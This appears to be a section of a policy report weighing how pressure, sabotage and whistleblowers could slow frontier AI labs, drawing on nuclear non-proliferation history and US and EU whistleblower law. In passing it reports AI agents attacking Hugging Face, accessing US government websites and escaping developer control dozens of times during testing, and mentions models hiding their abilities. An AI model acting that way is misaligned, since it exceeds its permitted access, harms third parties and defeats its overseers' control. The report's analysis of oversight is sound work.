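Security spending alone would probably slow a lab very little. Suppose protection against sabotage used a tenth of a lab's research compute. In the simple model of research used earlier, the lab would progress at about 95% of its former speed (0.9^0.45), or 90% if AI did all the research labour. A lab that believed it was close to superintelligence would gladly accept that slowdown.

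## Have sanctions, sabotage and military strikes stopped weapons programmes?

No government is known to have attacked a data centre to slow AI research, so the best evidence on whether such pressure works comes from nuclear weapons programmes. Since the 1970s, states have used sanctions, threats to end alliances, malware and bombs to try to stop other countries from building nuclear weapons.

Pressure can be credited with a delay only if the programme would otherwise have gone faster. That is hard to establish, because many nuclear programmes were slow and badly run before anyone interfered. The last column of this table therefore involves a good deal of judgement.

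| Case | Pressure | What the programme did next | Delay the pressure can claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea, 1974–76 | The US threatened its nuclear aid and the alliance | Suspended weapons work, kept some related research | No bomb in 50 years, though the programme was weak |
| Taiwan, 1973–88 | Blocked sales, American inspections, repeated protests | Stopped and restarted until the US closed it down in 1988 | Perhaps a decade by 1988, and no bomb since |
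| Iraq, 1981 | Israel bombed the Osirak reactor | Began a secret weapons programme by a slower route | Disputed, and possibly less than zero |
| Syria, 2007 | Israel bombed a reactor | Did not rebuild it | About four years, until civil war made rebuilding unlikely |
| Iran, 2009–10 | The Stuxnet malware | Replaced broken centrifuges and expanded | Somewhere between nothing and two years |
| Iran, 2012–19 | Sanctions, then a deal | Cut back enrichment and admitted more inspectors | About three and a half years under the full deal |
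| Iran, from June 2025 | Israeli and American strikes | Kept inspectors out of the bombed sites | Unknown |

### Pressure from a protector

South Korea's president, Park Chung Hee, authorised a nuclear weapons programme in late 1974. The US had withdrawn a division from the country in 1971 and approached China without consulting him, so he feared it would abandon South Korea. To get plutonium, his officials tried to buy a research reactor from Canada and a reprocessing plant from France. Reprocessing plants extract plutonium from used reactor fuel.

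South Korea also wanted American reactors for its power stations and needed American loans to pay for them. In a declassified memo at the National Security Archive, US officials proposed warning Seoul that it would lose $249 million in reactor credits if it bought the French plant. *The Falling-Out of Nuclear Suppliers* (Choi and Lee, 2024) describes how the US couldn't stop the sales alone and also had to win over the other suppliers. Park ended the French talks in January 1976 and suspended the weapons programme that December, after American officials told his government that the programme threatened the alliance.

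American threats weren't the only reason South Korea stopped its nuclear weapons programme. Hayes and Moon (2011), in *Park Chung Hee, the CIA, and the Bomb*, draw on a 1978 CIA report that partly attributed the decision to the programme's poor results. Its warhead team of about 50 had made little progress and often quarrelled. Hayes and Moon think reassurance about US protection mattered most. In August 1976, after North Korean soldiers killed two Americans at the border, the US sent warships and flew daily practice bombing runs, which impressed Park.

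The pressure worked less well when the US seemed to be leaving South Korea. In January 1977 President Carter ordered American nuclear weapons and another division out of the country. Work on missiles resumed that September, and some researchers wanted to keep the nuclear option open. Promises alone had achieved little. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2017), the nuclear weapons programme continued for more than a year and a half after South Korea's parliament ratified the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

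The US had to watch Taiwan for much longer. When Taiwan tried to buy a reprocessing plant from a West German company, American diplomats protested in Bonn on 25 January 1973. A German official replied that commercial interests made the sale hard to stop, but the company withdrew within two weeks. The US confronted Taiwan again in 1976, 1977 and 1978, each time over new evidence of suspicious work. It sent teams of experts to inspect laboratories and demanded that Taiwan redirect its research towards producing power. Taiwan's premier, Chiang Ching-kuo, complained that the US was treating his country "in a fashion which few other countries would tolerate" (Burr, *U.S. Opposed Taiwanese Bomb during 1970s*, 2007).

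A CIA informant helped end Taiwan's nuclear weapons programme. Chang Hsien-yi, a colonel and senior engineer at Taiwan's main nuclear laboratory, began informing for the CIA in 1984 and photographed secret documents. In January 1988 the CIA moved him and his family to the US. His evidence was too strong for Taiwan to deny, according to Cheung's *How a CIA informant stopped Taiwan from developing nuclear weapons*. American specialists then dismantled a plutonium plant and oversaw the removal of used fuel, and Taiwan shut down its research reactor.

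In 1972 American intelligence thought Taiwan was unlikely to have a usable weapon before 1978. Taiwan still had none in 1988, so the pressure could have delayed the programme by up to ten years by then, although technical problems may account for some of that delay. The experts Cheung cites think the programme was close to success when it ended.

Taiwan's dependence on American protection raised p, q and C in the deterrence condition. American inspectors and informants made detection likely, years of American protests made a response believable, and losing that protection could have harmed Taiwan more than a bomb would have helped it. The US had no such leverage over China, which tested its first bomb in 1964. *New Archival Evidence on Taiwanese "Nuclear Intentions", 1966-1976* (Burr, 1999) contrasts the two cases and notes that President Johnson thought attacking Chinese nuclear sites was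 too risky and found embargoes useless.

But a protector can't make this threat too freely. Both governments wanted a bomb because they doubted the US would stay, so if the US had carried out the threat, it would have confirmed their doubts and lost its leverage. The threat worked because giving up the bomb was also the best way to keep the alliance.

### Why sanctions look worse than they are

American sanctions stopped only 3 of the 22 nuclear weapons programmes they targeted after work had begun. The failures include South Africa, Pakistan and North Korea. The count comes from a book by the political scientist Nicholas Miller, which several scholars review in *ISSF Roundtable XI-9* (Saunders, Coe and colleagues, 2019).

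Miller (2014), in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions*, argues that this figure misses most of the effect of sanctions. In the late 1970s Congress made sanctions much more likely by writing them into law. Leaders who depended on the US could foresee the sanctions a weapons programme would bring, and mostly didn't start one. The governments that went ahead were isolated or determined, so sanctions rarely stopped them. Using data on countries worldwide from 1950 to 2000, Miller found that those dependent on the US were less likely to start programmes once the threat of sanctions was credible. Nearly a dozen states began programmes between 1960 and 1980, but only a couple did in the following decades, according to Miller.

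This selection problem can be large. Suppose 30 governments want a bomb. The threat of sanctions dissuades 18 of them before they start, and sanctions then stop 2 of the 12 that go ahead. Counting only the sanctions imposed gives a success rate of 17% (2 of 12), but the policy stopped 67% of the governments (20 of 30).

The correction can also go too far, because some governments that never started may have had other reasons not to. If 12 of the 18 that never started would have given up anyway, only 18 governments overall were serious, and the policy stopped 8 of them, or 44%. Nobody can observe which governments were serious, so the accuracy of an estimate depends on how well the study accounts for these other reasons.

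Miller's result holds after allowing for membership of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. But the countries that export nuclear technology also began to coordinate their controls in the mid-1970s. Julia Macdonald, one of the reviewers, thinks the effects of American policy are difficult to separate from such changes. Another, Andrew Coe, argues that the Soviet Union also helped by restraining its own allies. The evidence that threats prevent programmes from starting is still fairly good, but it doesn't show how much of the decline sanctions alone caused.

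A threat can fail when the country making it needs the target's help with something else. The US imposed sanctions on Pakistan over its nuclear programme in the late 1970s, but largely set the issue aside after the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in 1979, because it wanted Pakistan's help against the Soviets. Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998.

Scholars disagree more about rewards. Miller finds them less effective than sanctions. Coe replies that France and Pakistan expected to receive the rewards whether or not they stopped, so those cases don't show whether a conditional offer would work. In *Delaying Doomsday* (2020), the political scientist Rupal Mehta gives rewards a larger role and argues that states are most likely to give up a programme when the US combines rewards with a threat of force.

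### Did the Osirak raid delay Iraq?

On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-supplied reactor near Baghdad that had not yet started operating. Supporters of the raid point out that Iraq lost its most obvious route to plutonium, and that France, its main supplier, refused to help its nuclear programme afterwards. Dick Cheney, defence secretary during the 1991 Gulf War, thanked the pilots for making that war easier.

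In *Revisiting Osirak*, Braut-Hegghammer used new Iraqi sources and reached a less favourable verdict. The attack led Iraq to start a secret weapons programme, but it also forced Iraq onto a harder and slower technical route. Her policy brief for the Belfer Center, *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*, adds that Iraq wanted the reactor to gain experience, not to make plutonium for weapons. By 1991 the secret programme had brought Iraq to the threshold of a bomb, despite gross inefficiency.

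Whether the raid gained time therefore depends on what Saddam Hussein would have done without it. *Saddam, Israel, and the Bomb* (Brands and Palkki, 2011) uses captured Iraqi records to show that by the late 1970s he wanted nuclear weapons so he could fight a conventional war against Israel. If he would have begun a serious programme by the mid-1980s anyway, the raid probably delayed it by removing the easiest route. But if he would have kept experimenting while French technicians and international inspectors watched, the raid brought an Iraqi bomb closer.

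The evidence that the 1981 raid made Iraq more determined to build a bomb seems stronger than the evidence that it brought a bomb closer. Iraq wanted a bomb before the raid, and some years later it had a large, secret organisation working on one. But a decade after the raid, that organisation still hadn't produced a weapon, partly because it had lost its foreign supplier.

Bombing didn't end Iraq's nuclear programme in 1991 either. The coalition didn't know where many of the nuclear facilities were, so UN inspectors had to dismantle what was left.

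### Syria's reactor and Stuxnet

Israel's raid on Syria's reactor in September 2007 was arguably more successful, since Syria cleared the site and never rebuilt. Syria had put everything in one place and depended on North Korean help, so it couldn't easily start again. The civil war that broke out in 2011 would probably have stopped the project anyway, so the raid may have added only about four years of delay. But it may also have prevented the Islamic State, which later captured the area around the site, from seizing a reactor.

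The US and Israel are widely believed to have built Stuxnet, a computer worm that researchers discovered in 2010. It spread into the control systems at Natanz, Iran's main enrichment plant, and changed the speed of the centrifuges until they broke. Meanwhile it sent normal readings to the operators, who spent months looking for faulty parts. In late 2009 and early 2010 Iran removed about 1,000 of the roughly 9,000 centrifuges at the plant.

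The number of centrifuges in use fell from about 4,900 in mid-2009 to about 3,800 in early 2010, then recovered to about 4,800 by that November. Some American officials nevertheless claimed a delay of one and a half to two years. *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?* (Barzashka, 2013) found the evidence of damage inconclusive and suggested that the attack might even have helped Iran, which learned to protect its machines. The higher estimates assume that Iran would otherwise have expanded much faster, so a delay of a few months is easier to defend.

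The hours that operators wasted on false readings may be a better guide to how sabotage would affect an AI lab than the broken machines. A lab can recover from an obvious failure by restoring a saved version of its model, but saved versions would help much less if a saboteur had subtly corrupted its experiments for months.

### Iran after the strikes

Sanctions and diplomacy restrained Iran for longer than Stuxnet did. American and European sanctions on Iran's oil and banks became much harsher in 2012, and in 2015 Iran agreed to limit enrichment in return for relief. American officials estimated that the deal lengthened the time Iran would need to make enough uranium for one bomb from two or three months to about a year. The deal took effect in January 2016, but President Trump withdrew from it in May 2018 while inspectors were still confirming that Iran was complying. Iran began to exceed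 the limits in mid-2019, and by 2021 it was enriching uranium to 60%, close to the roughly 90% that weapons usually need.

On 12 June 2025 Iran told the IAEA about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit the next day, but Israel began bombing that morning. Over 12 days Israel and the US destroyed or badly damaged Iran's other enrichment plants. Early American estimates of the delay to Iran's programme ranged from a few months to two years. Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026) reports that nuclear sites were attacked again in the war that began on 28 February 2026.

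The strikes clearly did great physical damage, but it is very hard to know how much of the programme survives. By the IAEA's last estimate before the bombing, Iran had about 440 kg of uranium enriched to 60%, enough for about ten bombs if enriched further. In mid-November 2026 the agency still had no access to any of the sites bombed in June 2025 and had never inspected the enrichment plant at Isfahan. It didn't know exactly where the plant was or whether it held nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

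The IAEA still inspects some of Iran's nuclear facilities, but not the ones that matter most. *U.S. and European Powers Press Iran to Restore IAEA Site Access* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the agency's only inspections in the latest quarter were at the undamaged Bushehr power station. Iran cited security concerns and an American offer of rewards for nuclear information as reasons for restricting access. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) quotes the US, Britain, France and Germany accusing Iran of "stonewalling".

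Losing inspectors can weaken the next threat. If a state faces the same stakes as the lab in the earlier examples and has a 0.8 chance of being detected, its expected loss from cheating is 0.8 × 0.8 × 30 = 19.2, which is more than the 10 it would gain. If the chance of detection falls to 0.4, the expected loss falls to 9.6 and cheating becomes worthwhile. The damage from the strikes may offset this by making a bomb more expensive to build, but it also gives Iran a stronger reason to want one.

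### How well do strikes work overall?

In the broadest study of the question, Matthew Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps examined 16 attacks on nuclear facilities from 1942 to 2007. They found that peacetime strikes caused modest delays, while wartime strikes were less effective because attackers missed their targets or didn't know where they were. *Military Strikes against Iran’s Nuclear Facilities* (Fuhrmann and Kreps, 2012) explains that only two of these attacks, the raids on Osirak and Syria, took place in peacetime. The finding that peacetime strikes cause delays therefore rests on two cases, one of which is in dispute.

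This evidence also has a selection bias. Governments tend to bomb a programme when they think they can destroy it, so past strikes probably worked better than a strike on a well-protected programme would. Fuhrmann and Kreps expected Iran to be much harder than Iraq or Syria because its sites were scattered and its own scientists could rebuild them. They also thought an attack fairly unlikely because Israel and Iran had never fought a direct war. Iran has since been attacked, but without inspectors nobody can say yet whether its scientists can rebuild the sites.

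They and Braut-Hegghammer both found that strikes work best early, when a country has little to rebuild and may decide that a bomb isn't worth the trouble. Early strikes are also the hardest to justify, because the danger is still uncertain. Attacking a country that has already mastered the technology may only speed up its programme. The leading AI labs are more like a country at that later stage. This is a problem for MAIM, because a state would be most willing to attack late.

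A reactor is also easier to destroy permanently than a model. Israel could set Iraq back by destroying one building that only a few countries could replace. A lab can keep copies of its weights and code in several places, and after an attack its researchers would still know how they built the model.

Fuhrmann and Kreps's *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, which uses an earlier dataset covering 1941 to 2000, found little sign that fear of retaliation or international condemnation deterred states from attacking. States were more likely to attack when they believed the other state might use nuclear weapons. This supports MAIM's prediction of attacks, but it isn't evidence that those attacks would stop a project.

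### Could chip makers and cloud providers stop a lab?

Pressure on South Korea and Taiwan to end their nuclear weapons programmes worked under four conditions that could also matter for AI. Both governments depended on US protection, the US discovered the programmes before either had a bomb, both could back down without losing everything, and alternative suppliers cooperated.

A frontier lab also depends heavily on other companies. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes an estimated 90% of the world's most advanced chips, according to Cheung. Many labs rent much of their compute from a few cloud providers, which could cut them off within hours. Stopping deliveries of new chips would take effect more slowly. Suppose a lab has a million chips and plans to double that number in a year. If deliveries stopped today, it would end the year with half the compute it had planned. In the simple model of research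 used earlier, it would then be progressing at about 73% of the speed it would otherwise have reached (0.5^0.45), or 50% if AI did all the research labour. If a cloud provider cut off half the lab's present chips, progress would slow by the same proportion immediately.

Google is less exposed than most because it designs its own AI chips and runs its own cloud, though it still needs outside manufacturers. SpaceX also has its own data centre.

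The suppliers also have little reason to act on their own. Chip makers and cloud companies make money when the labs grow, and several have invested in them. The West German company that wanted to sell Taiwan a reprocessing plant had a similar interest in the sale, and it withdrew only under pressure from its government. So the US government holds most of the leverage over American labs, and could try to use its powers to allocate scarce chips. But it also wants the labs' help against China and has put their models on military networks, which makes a threat to cut the labs off less credible, as with Pakistan in 1979.

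Early detection is more of a problem. The US put pressure on Seoul before it had a reprocessing plant, whereas the leading labs already have huge numbers of chips and are automating research. Miller's 14% success rate against existing programmes shouldn't be applied directly to labs, because most of those programmes belonged to governments that, unlike a commercial lab in California, had little to lose from American sanctions.

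Commercial success can make a lab easier to control, as civil nuclear power did for states. *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (Miller, 2017) finds that countries with nuclear power stations are no more likely than others to seek or acquire the bomb, partly because the stations attract monitoring and make those countries more vulnerable to sanctions. A lab with a billion users is similarly visible and vulnerable. A secret government project with its own chips and no customers would be much harder to monitor or put under pressure.

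A lab also needs a way to back down. When the US blocked Taiwan's reprocessing plant in 1973, it offered to support plans to process the fuel abroad, so Taiwan could keep its power stations running. A government could similarly let a lab that stopped training new models keep serving customers with its existing ones. The lab would find this easier to accept if its rivals had to stop too.

The lab must also believe that the offer will last. Miller (2019) recommends making relief from sanctions prompt and meaningful after a deal. Iran lost much of its relief when the US withdrew from the nuclear deal in 2018. Libya gave up its weapons programmes in 2003, and eight years later NATO aircraft helped rebels overthrow its leader, Muammar Gaddafi. North Korea has cited Libya as a reason to keep its own weapons. A lab that complies won't be bombed, but it may fear that the next administration will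 drop the rules, which would benefit whichever rival had prepared to race.

In AI, countries differ most in their access to alternative suppliers. Taiwan looked for reprocessing technology in the US, France and West Germany, and assembled a small facility with equipment from several countries. An American lab has fewer possible suppliers of advanced chips, but it could switch cloud providers unless the government stopped all of them from serving it.

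Chinese labs can use Huawei's chips instead, though these are less advanced and far fewer. American chip controls may therefore affect Chinese labs much as losing French help affected Iraq, by forcing them onto a slower route while giving their government a stronger reason to become self-sufficient. The controls could still gain the US some time, but as China learns to make more of its own chips, the US will have less leverage when it threatens to cut off supplies.

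## What can whistleblowers change?

A whistleblower is an insider who reports danger or wrongdoing to a regulator, a legislature or the public. An engineer on a project knows what outsiders can only guess, such as what the lab is training and whether anybody is watching the model. For a warning to slow a lab, the insider has to notice the danger, decide to speak and choose whom to tell. The listener then has to believe the warning, and someone with power over the project has to act.

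In 2026, two OpenAI employees emailed top executives to say that the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during tests. This was months before the models attacked Hugging Face, a start-up that hosts AI software. The executives, who were best placed to fix the problem, replied that testing had to move as fast as possible so the models could come out on time. The employees said the company added no safeguards, according to *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026), a New York Times report in Business Standard. OpenAI's spokesman responded that the company takes every safety concern seriously and has internal channels for them, as Yang (2026) reported for the Chinese outlet DoNews.

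An insider who can't persuade managers can go to the board. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, partly because of complaints from senior executives. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, and Altman was back within five days. The board had believed the complaints and had the legal power to act on them, but it couldn't keep Altman from returning.

### Why insiders stay quiet

Until 2024 OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticise the company, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who now runs the AI Futures Project, refused and put nearly $2 million at risk, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). OpenAI backed down after the press reported the terms.

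In June 2024 Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". Another obstacle, they wrote, is that most whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal activity. Training a model that might escape its developer's control usually isn't illegal.

Employees also fear for their jobs. In January 2026, OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks after she objected to a product launch. The company said she had discriminated against a male colleague on the basis of sex, which she denies. Sayidali and colleagues point out that almost nobody can prove such a dismissal was retaliation, and that this alone discourages others from speaking up.

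OpenAI fired three more safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, in early October. Two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR, the outside evaluator. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports their claim that OpenAI was punishing them for speaking out about safety or working with outside researchers. OpenAI said that all three had broken its rules on sensitive information more than once, and that it doesn't fire people for raising concerns. CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* quotes the company as saying it acted after "a thorough investigation".

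Outsiders can't tell who is right. Wang said the company had cited her access to an executive's email. She said she had once needed that access for work and couldn't get IT to remove it. Whatever the reason for the firings, they may make employees wary of evaluators. That would weaken embedded audits and the staff interviews that some slowdown plans rely on, since both need employees to talk freely.

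Finally, the official who receives a warning may be unable to judge it. An inspector who hears that a factory is dumping chemicals knows where to take a sample, but checking a report that a model seems to be hiding its abilities may take weeks of work by people with access to the model. Very few of those people work for governments.

### What the law protects

| Law | Whom it protects | What they may report | What follows retaliation |
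|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, with the state's older labour law | All employees for breaches of the law; only staff responsible for safety incidents for catastrophic risks | Breaches, including of SB 53 itself, or a catastrophic risk | Damages, court orders, legal fees, and a state fine of up to $10,000 |
| New York's labour law | Employees, former employees and individual contractors | Breaches, or a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety | Reinstatement, back pay, sometimes punitive damages |
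| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (a federal bill) | AI employees; the version in the defence bill adds contractors | Breaches of federal law, or a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security | Reinstatement, double back pay, damages |
| EU whistleblower directive | Employees, contractors, job applicants, former staff, and colleagues or relatives who might suffer | Breaches of listed EU laws, including the AI Act since August 2026 | Compensation and interim relief, under national law |

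SB 53 forbids a developer to adopt or enforce any contract or policy, including a secrecy agreement, that stops staff from making protected reports, according to Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025). Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel, give the person who made a report monthly updates, and tell the board about reports every quarter. A warning like the one OpenAI's executives dismissed could therefore reach the board within three months.

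But the law sets a very high bar for danger. A catastrophic risk has to threaten more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* notes that a risk of 49 deaths seems not to count. An engineer who expected a model to break out of a test and hack one start-up might not have qualified for protection. The law also protects only employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing" the risk of incidents, which could mean anyone in information security or only a small safety team. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed the group. The law doesn't cover contractors, though labs often hire them to test models.

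Protection under SB 53 also depends on whom the insider tells. The law covers reports of catastrophic risk to California's attorney general, a federal authority, or someone in the company with the power to deal with the problem. It doesn't list journalists or private evaluators such as METR.

SB 53 requires large developers to follow their own published safety frameworks and forbids them to make misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Any employee who reasonably believes the company has broken these rules can report it to the state, without meeting the high standard set by the catastrophic-risk provision. This route may be more useful, because an official can compare what the lab promised with what it did.

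Securities law offers a similar route. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the money it collects in cases worth more than $1 million. Now that Anthropic is a listed company, its staff also have federal protection if they report that it has misled investors, which could include misleading them about safety.

The federal bill would fill the largest gap, because it would protect whistleblowers who warn about a danger even if the danger is legal and not catastrophic. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it in May 2025, and in June 2026 he and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly the same protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Congress was still working on that bill in early December. IFP also wants Congress to protect whistleblowers as part of a law on automated AI research.

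The EU's AI Office has accepted reports through an encrypted, anonymous online channel since November 2025. It is a better recipient than most American offices because it has legal powers to act on them. But courts in EU countries enforce the EU's whistleblower directive, so it would do little for someone a lab fired in San Francisco. Google DeepMind's staff in London rely on British law, which has protected reports of danger to health or safety since the 1990s but provides no AI regulator to receive them.

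### Did any disclosure delay a model?

A disclosure led OpenAI to change its exit agreements in 2024, but this had no direct effect on its models. Two cases in 2025 also ended with a company changing a decision. In April, 12 former OpenAI employees asked a federal court to hear their objections to a plan to remove the company from its nonprofit's control. OpenAI dropped that part of the plan in May, after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who had legal power over the nonprofit. In August, Reuters published parts of a leaked Meta document that allowed chatbots to have "sensual" conversations with children. Meta confirmed the document was real and removed the passages. Anyone who read the passages could see the problem, which is rarely true of a warning about a training run.

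Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September 2026 is the best candidate for a disclosure that slowed frontier development. Coxon, who had worked on pretraining there and at OpenAI, wrote on X that the companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives" (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). The post got more than 100 million views within days. Anthropic's alignment science lead, Evan Hubinger, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). The News International's *Anthropic insider’s viral resignation reaches congress* (2026) argues that lawmakers paid attention because a senior colleague had backed Coxon up.

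On 12 September Dario Amodei called on the industry to slow down and promised outside evaluators embedded access to Anthropic. Altman matched that commitment the same day. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models on 25 September, and three days later it said it wouldn't release its newest model, GPT-6.1 Astra.

Coxon's post probably affected when the leaders spoke and how strongly, but there is no good evidence that it delayed a model. Other events could explain what followed. The Hugging Face attack had already alarmed the industry, and more than 1,000 lab employees had called for pacing in July. On 6 September, before the resignation became public, Sloan (2026), in *Pacing consensus*, quoted OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, as hoping that voluntary slowdowns would "become commonplace". OpenAI's pause also came as news broke that its agents had accessed US government websites,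 which is a more pressing reason to stop than a resignation at a rival.

It didn't produce a federal law either. On 16 September a coalition including the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) cited "multiple whistleblower accounts" in asking the Senate for binding safety standards. Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills that month. The New York City Council's speaker, Julie Menin, then invited Coxon to a hearing on 5 October, according to The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026), but a city council has little say over how a lab in San Francisco trains its models.

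California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has more power. In November he sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* quotes current and former employees on the danger of losing control of AI. It also alleges that OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. By mid-October the company had published 19 cases of misbehaviour. The two figures may use different definitions, but the gap suggests that legal demands can reveal much more than companies disclose voluntarily. Even so, the complaint accuses OpenAI of answering subpoenas mostly with public information and redacted messages. If Bonta wins, a court could order OpenAI to change how it tests models, a change no employee has managed to bring about alone.

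### What studies of whistleblowing have found

Most of the evidence on whistleblowers comes from studies of corporate fraud. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), Dyck, Morse and Zingales examined 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed 17% of them, more than the media (13%), auditors (10%) or the SEC (7%).

Rewards seem to make employees much more likely to expose fraud. Under the False Claims Act, someone who exposes fraud against the federal government can receive a share of the money it recovers. This matters most in health care, where the government pays many of the bills. In the study, employees exposed 41% of the frauds in health care and 14% in other industries. Other differences between the industries may explain part of that gap, and the study could count only frauds that somebody had exposed.

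If AI whistleblowers received a percentage of fines, their rewards would be small under SB 53. Thirty percent of its maximum $1 million fine is $300,000, far less than the value of the shares Kokotajlo risked. The same percentage of a large EU fine would be much more, but the EU offers no such reward.

Whistleblowing can also discourage later misconduct. Jaron Wilde (2017) found that companies whose employees filed federal retaliation complaints between 2003 and 2010 misreported their finances less after the complaints, compared with similar companies, and that the effect lasted at least two years. Berger and Lee (2022) estimated that the SEC whistleblower reward programme, which Congress created in 2010, reduced accounting fraud by 12% to 22% among companies newly exposed to this kind of law, compared with companies that already faced similar state laws. These results probably overstate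 what AI whistleblowers could achieve today, because accounting fraud is illegal and leaves records, and the SEC has accountants to read them and the power to punish it.

Retaliation is common, though estimates vary. Dyck and colleagues found that in 82% of cases with a named employee, the whistleblower was fired, quit under pressure or had their duties significantly changed. The US Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears federal employees' appeals, surveyed government staff in 1992 and 2010. Both times, about a third of those who thought others had identified them as the source of a report said they had faced reprisals or threats. The 82% figure comes from very large frauds, where managers had more to lose.

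Legal protection for whistleblowers often fails in practice. In *Unfulfilled Expectations* (2007), Richard Moberly studied the first three years of claims under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which protects employees who report fraud at listed companies. Employees won 3.6% of cases at the first stage and 6.5% of appeals. Some claims were surely weak, but many employees lost on questions such as whether the law covered them. SB 53's definition of a covered employee is vague enough to allow the same arguments.

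### Vanunu and Millstone

Mordechai Vanunu, a technician at Dimona, Israel's secret nuclear weapons site, took about 60 photographs there and gave them to the Sunday Times, which published his account in October 1986. Experts who studied his evidence estimated that Israel had enough material for 100 to 200 warheads, far more than most outsiders had thought. Israel kept its weapons despite the disclosure. Before the account was published, Israeli agents lured Vanunu from London to Rome and kidnapped him. He spent 18 years in prison, more than 11 in solitary confinement.

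People believed Vanunu, but nobody with power over Dimona wanted to close it. Israel hadn't joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so international inspectors had no right to enter. The US had leverage over Israel, but since 1969 it had quietly tolerated the programme as long as Israel didn't announce it.

George Galatis, an engineer at the Millstone nuclear power plant in Connecticut, made a much smaller discovery in 1992. Workers refuelling one of the plant's three reactors were moving all its hot fuel into a cooling pool at once, and sooner than the plant's safety rules permitted. The rules normally allowed them to move only about a third. Galatis argued with managers for about 18 months and then went to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), whose staff had known of the practice for years without stopping it.

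In August 1995 he and a campaign group petitioned the NRC, and in March 1996 *Time* put the story on its cover. By the end of that month all three reactors were shut, for refuelling or repairs, and the NRC wouldn't let any restart without a vote of its commissioners. It also ordered the owner to bring in outsiders to oversee how it handled employees' concerns. One reactor restarted in mid-1998 and another in 1999. The owner retired the third, partly because it was no longer worth the cost. In 1999 the company pleaded guilty to 25 federal crimes and paid $10 million.

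The NRC could act because a nuclear plant needs an NRC licence to run. It only had to prove that the plant had broken written rules, not that an accident was coming. Even so, it ignored the problem until Galatis and the press embarrassed it. Leverage also mattered for defectors. Chang Hsien-yi's evidence ended Taiwan's nuclear programme because it reached a government with power over Taiwan, whereas the governments that heard from the Soviet defectors Pasechnik and Alibek had much less power over Moscow.

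An AI whistleblower in the United States is in a weaker position than Galatis. SB 53 requires a lab to follow its own safety framework, so officials have some written rules to check it against, but a lab needs no licence to train a model. LawAI notes that the state office receiving incident reports has no clear power to make a company change its behaviour, and that the attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene unless someone has broken the law.

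Some made-up numbers show why this matters. If 20 people know about a dangerous project and each has a 5% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is

1 − 0.95^20 ≈ 64%

If officials believe half of such reports and someone acts on 30% of those, the chance of action is about 10%. Protections that made each person twice as likely to speak would raise it to 13%. Getting someone to act on 60% of the believed reports would raise it to 19%. That might also persuade more people to speak, because the federal employees in the 2010 survey cared more about whether their agency would act on a report than about what might happen to them.

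### False alarms, leaks and secrecy

Insiders can be wrong. In June 2022 Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer, told the press that the company's chatbot LaMDA was sentient. Most experts disagreed, and Google fired him for breaking its confidentiality rules. The episode did little harm, but a false alarm about a frontier model could delay a lab by months if officials stopped the project before checking the claim. Rewards might also attract bad reports. The SEC received nearly 25,000 tips in its 2024 financial year, more than half of them from two people, and paid awards to 47 whistleblowers.

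The SEC can tolerate those odds because it checks tips privately before it acts. An AI regulator could do the same if it had enough experts, so false alarms are mainly a reason to hire experts for the office that receives the tips. They are a stronger objection to going straight to the public, because nobody checks the claim first.

Leaks to rivals are a more serious problem. As with auditors' findings, evidence that a training method is dangerous may also show a competitor how to use it. The 2024 letter accepted that reports should avoid releasing confidential information unnecessarily, and that employees should raise concerns privately first once an adequate anonymous process exists. American law lets employees give trade secrets to a government official in confidence, but only to report a suspected breach of the law. Congress could extend this protection to reports of serious danger, which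 would give insiders less reason to go to a newspaper.

Labs may respond to whistleblowers by telling fewer people what they are doing. In the example above, cutting the number who know from 20 to 5 reduces the chance that anyone reports the project from 64% to 23%. Because labs also have to protect this information from spies, it would be hard to prove that a lab was limiting access to hide a project from its own safety staff. But secrecy can also hurt the lab, because researchers who can't see one another's work repeat mistakes and miss useful results, and fewer people can notice when a model starts to misbehave.

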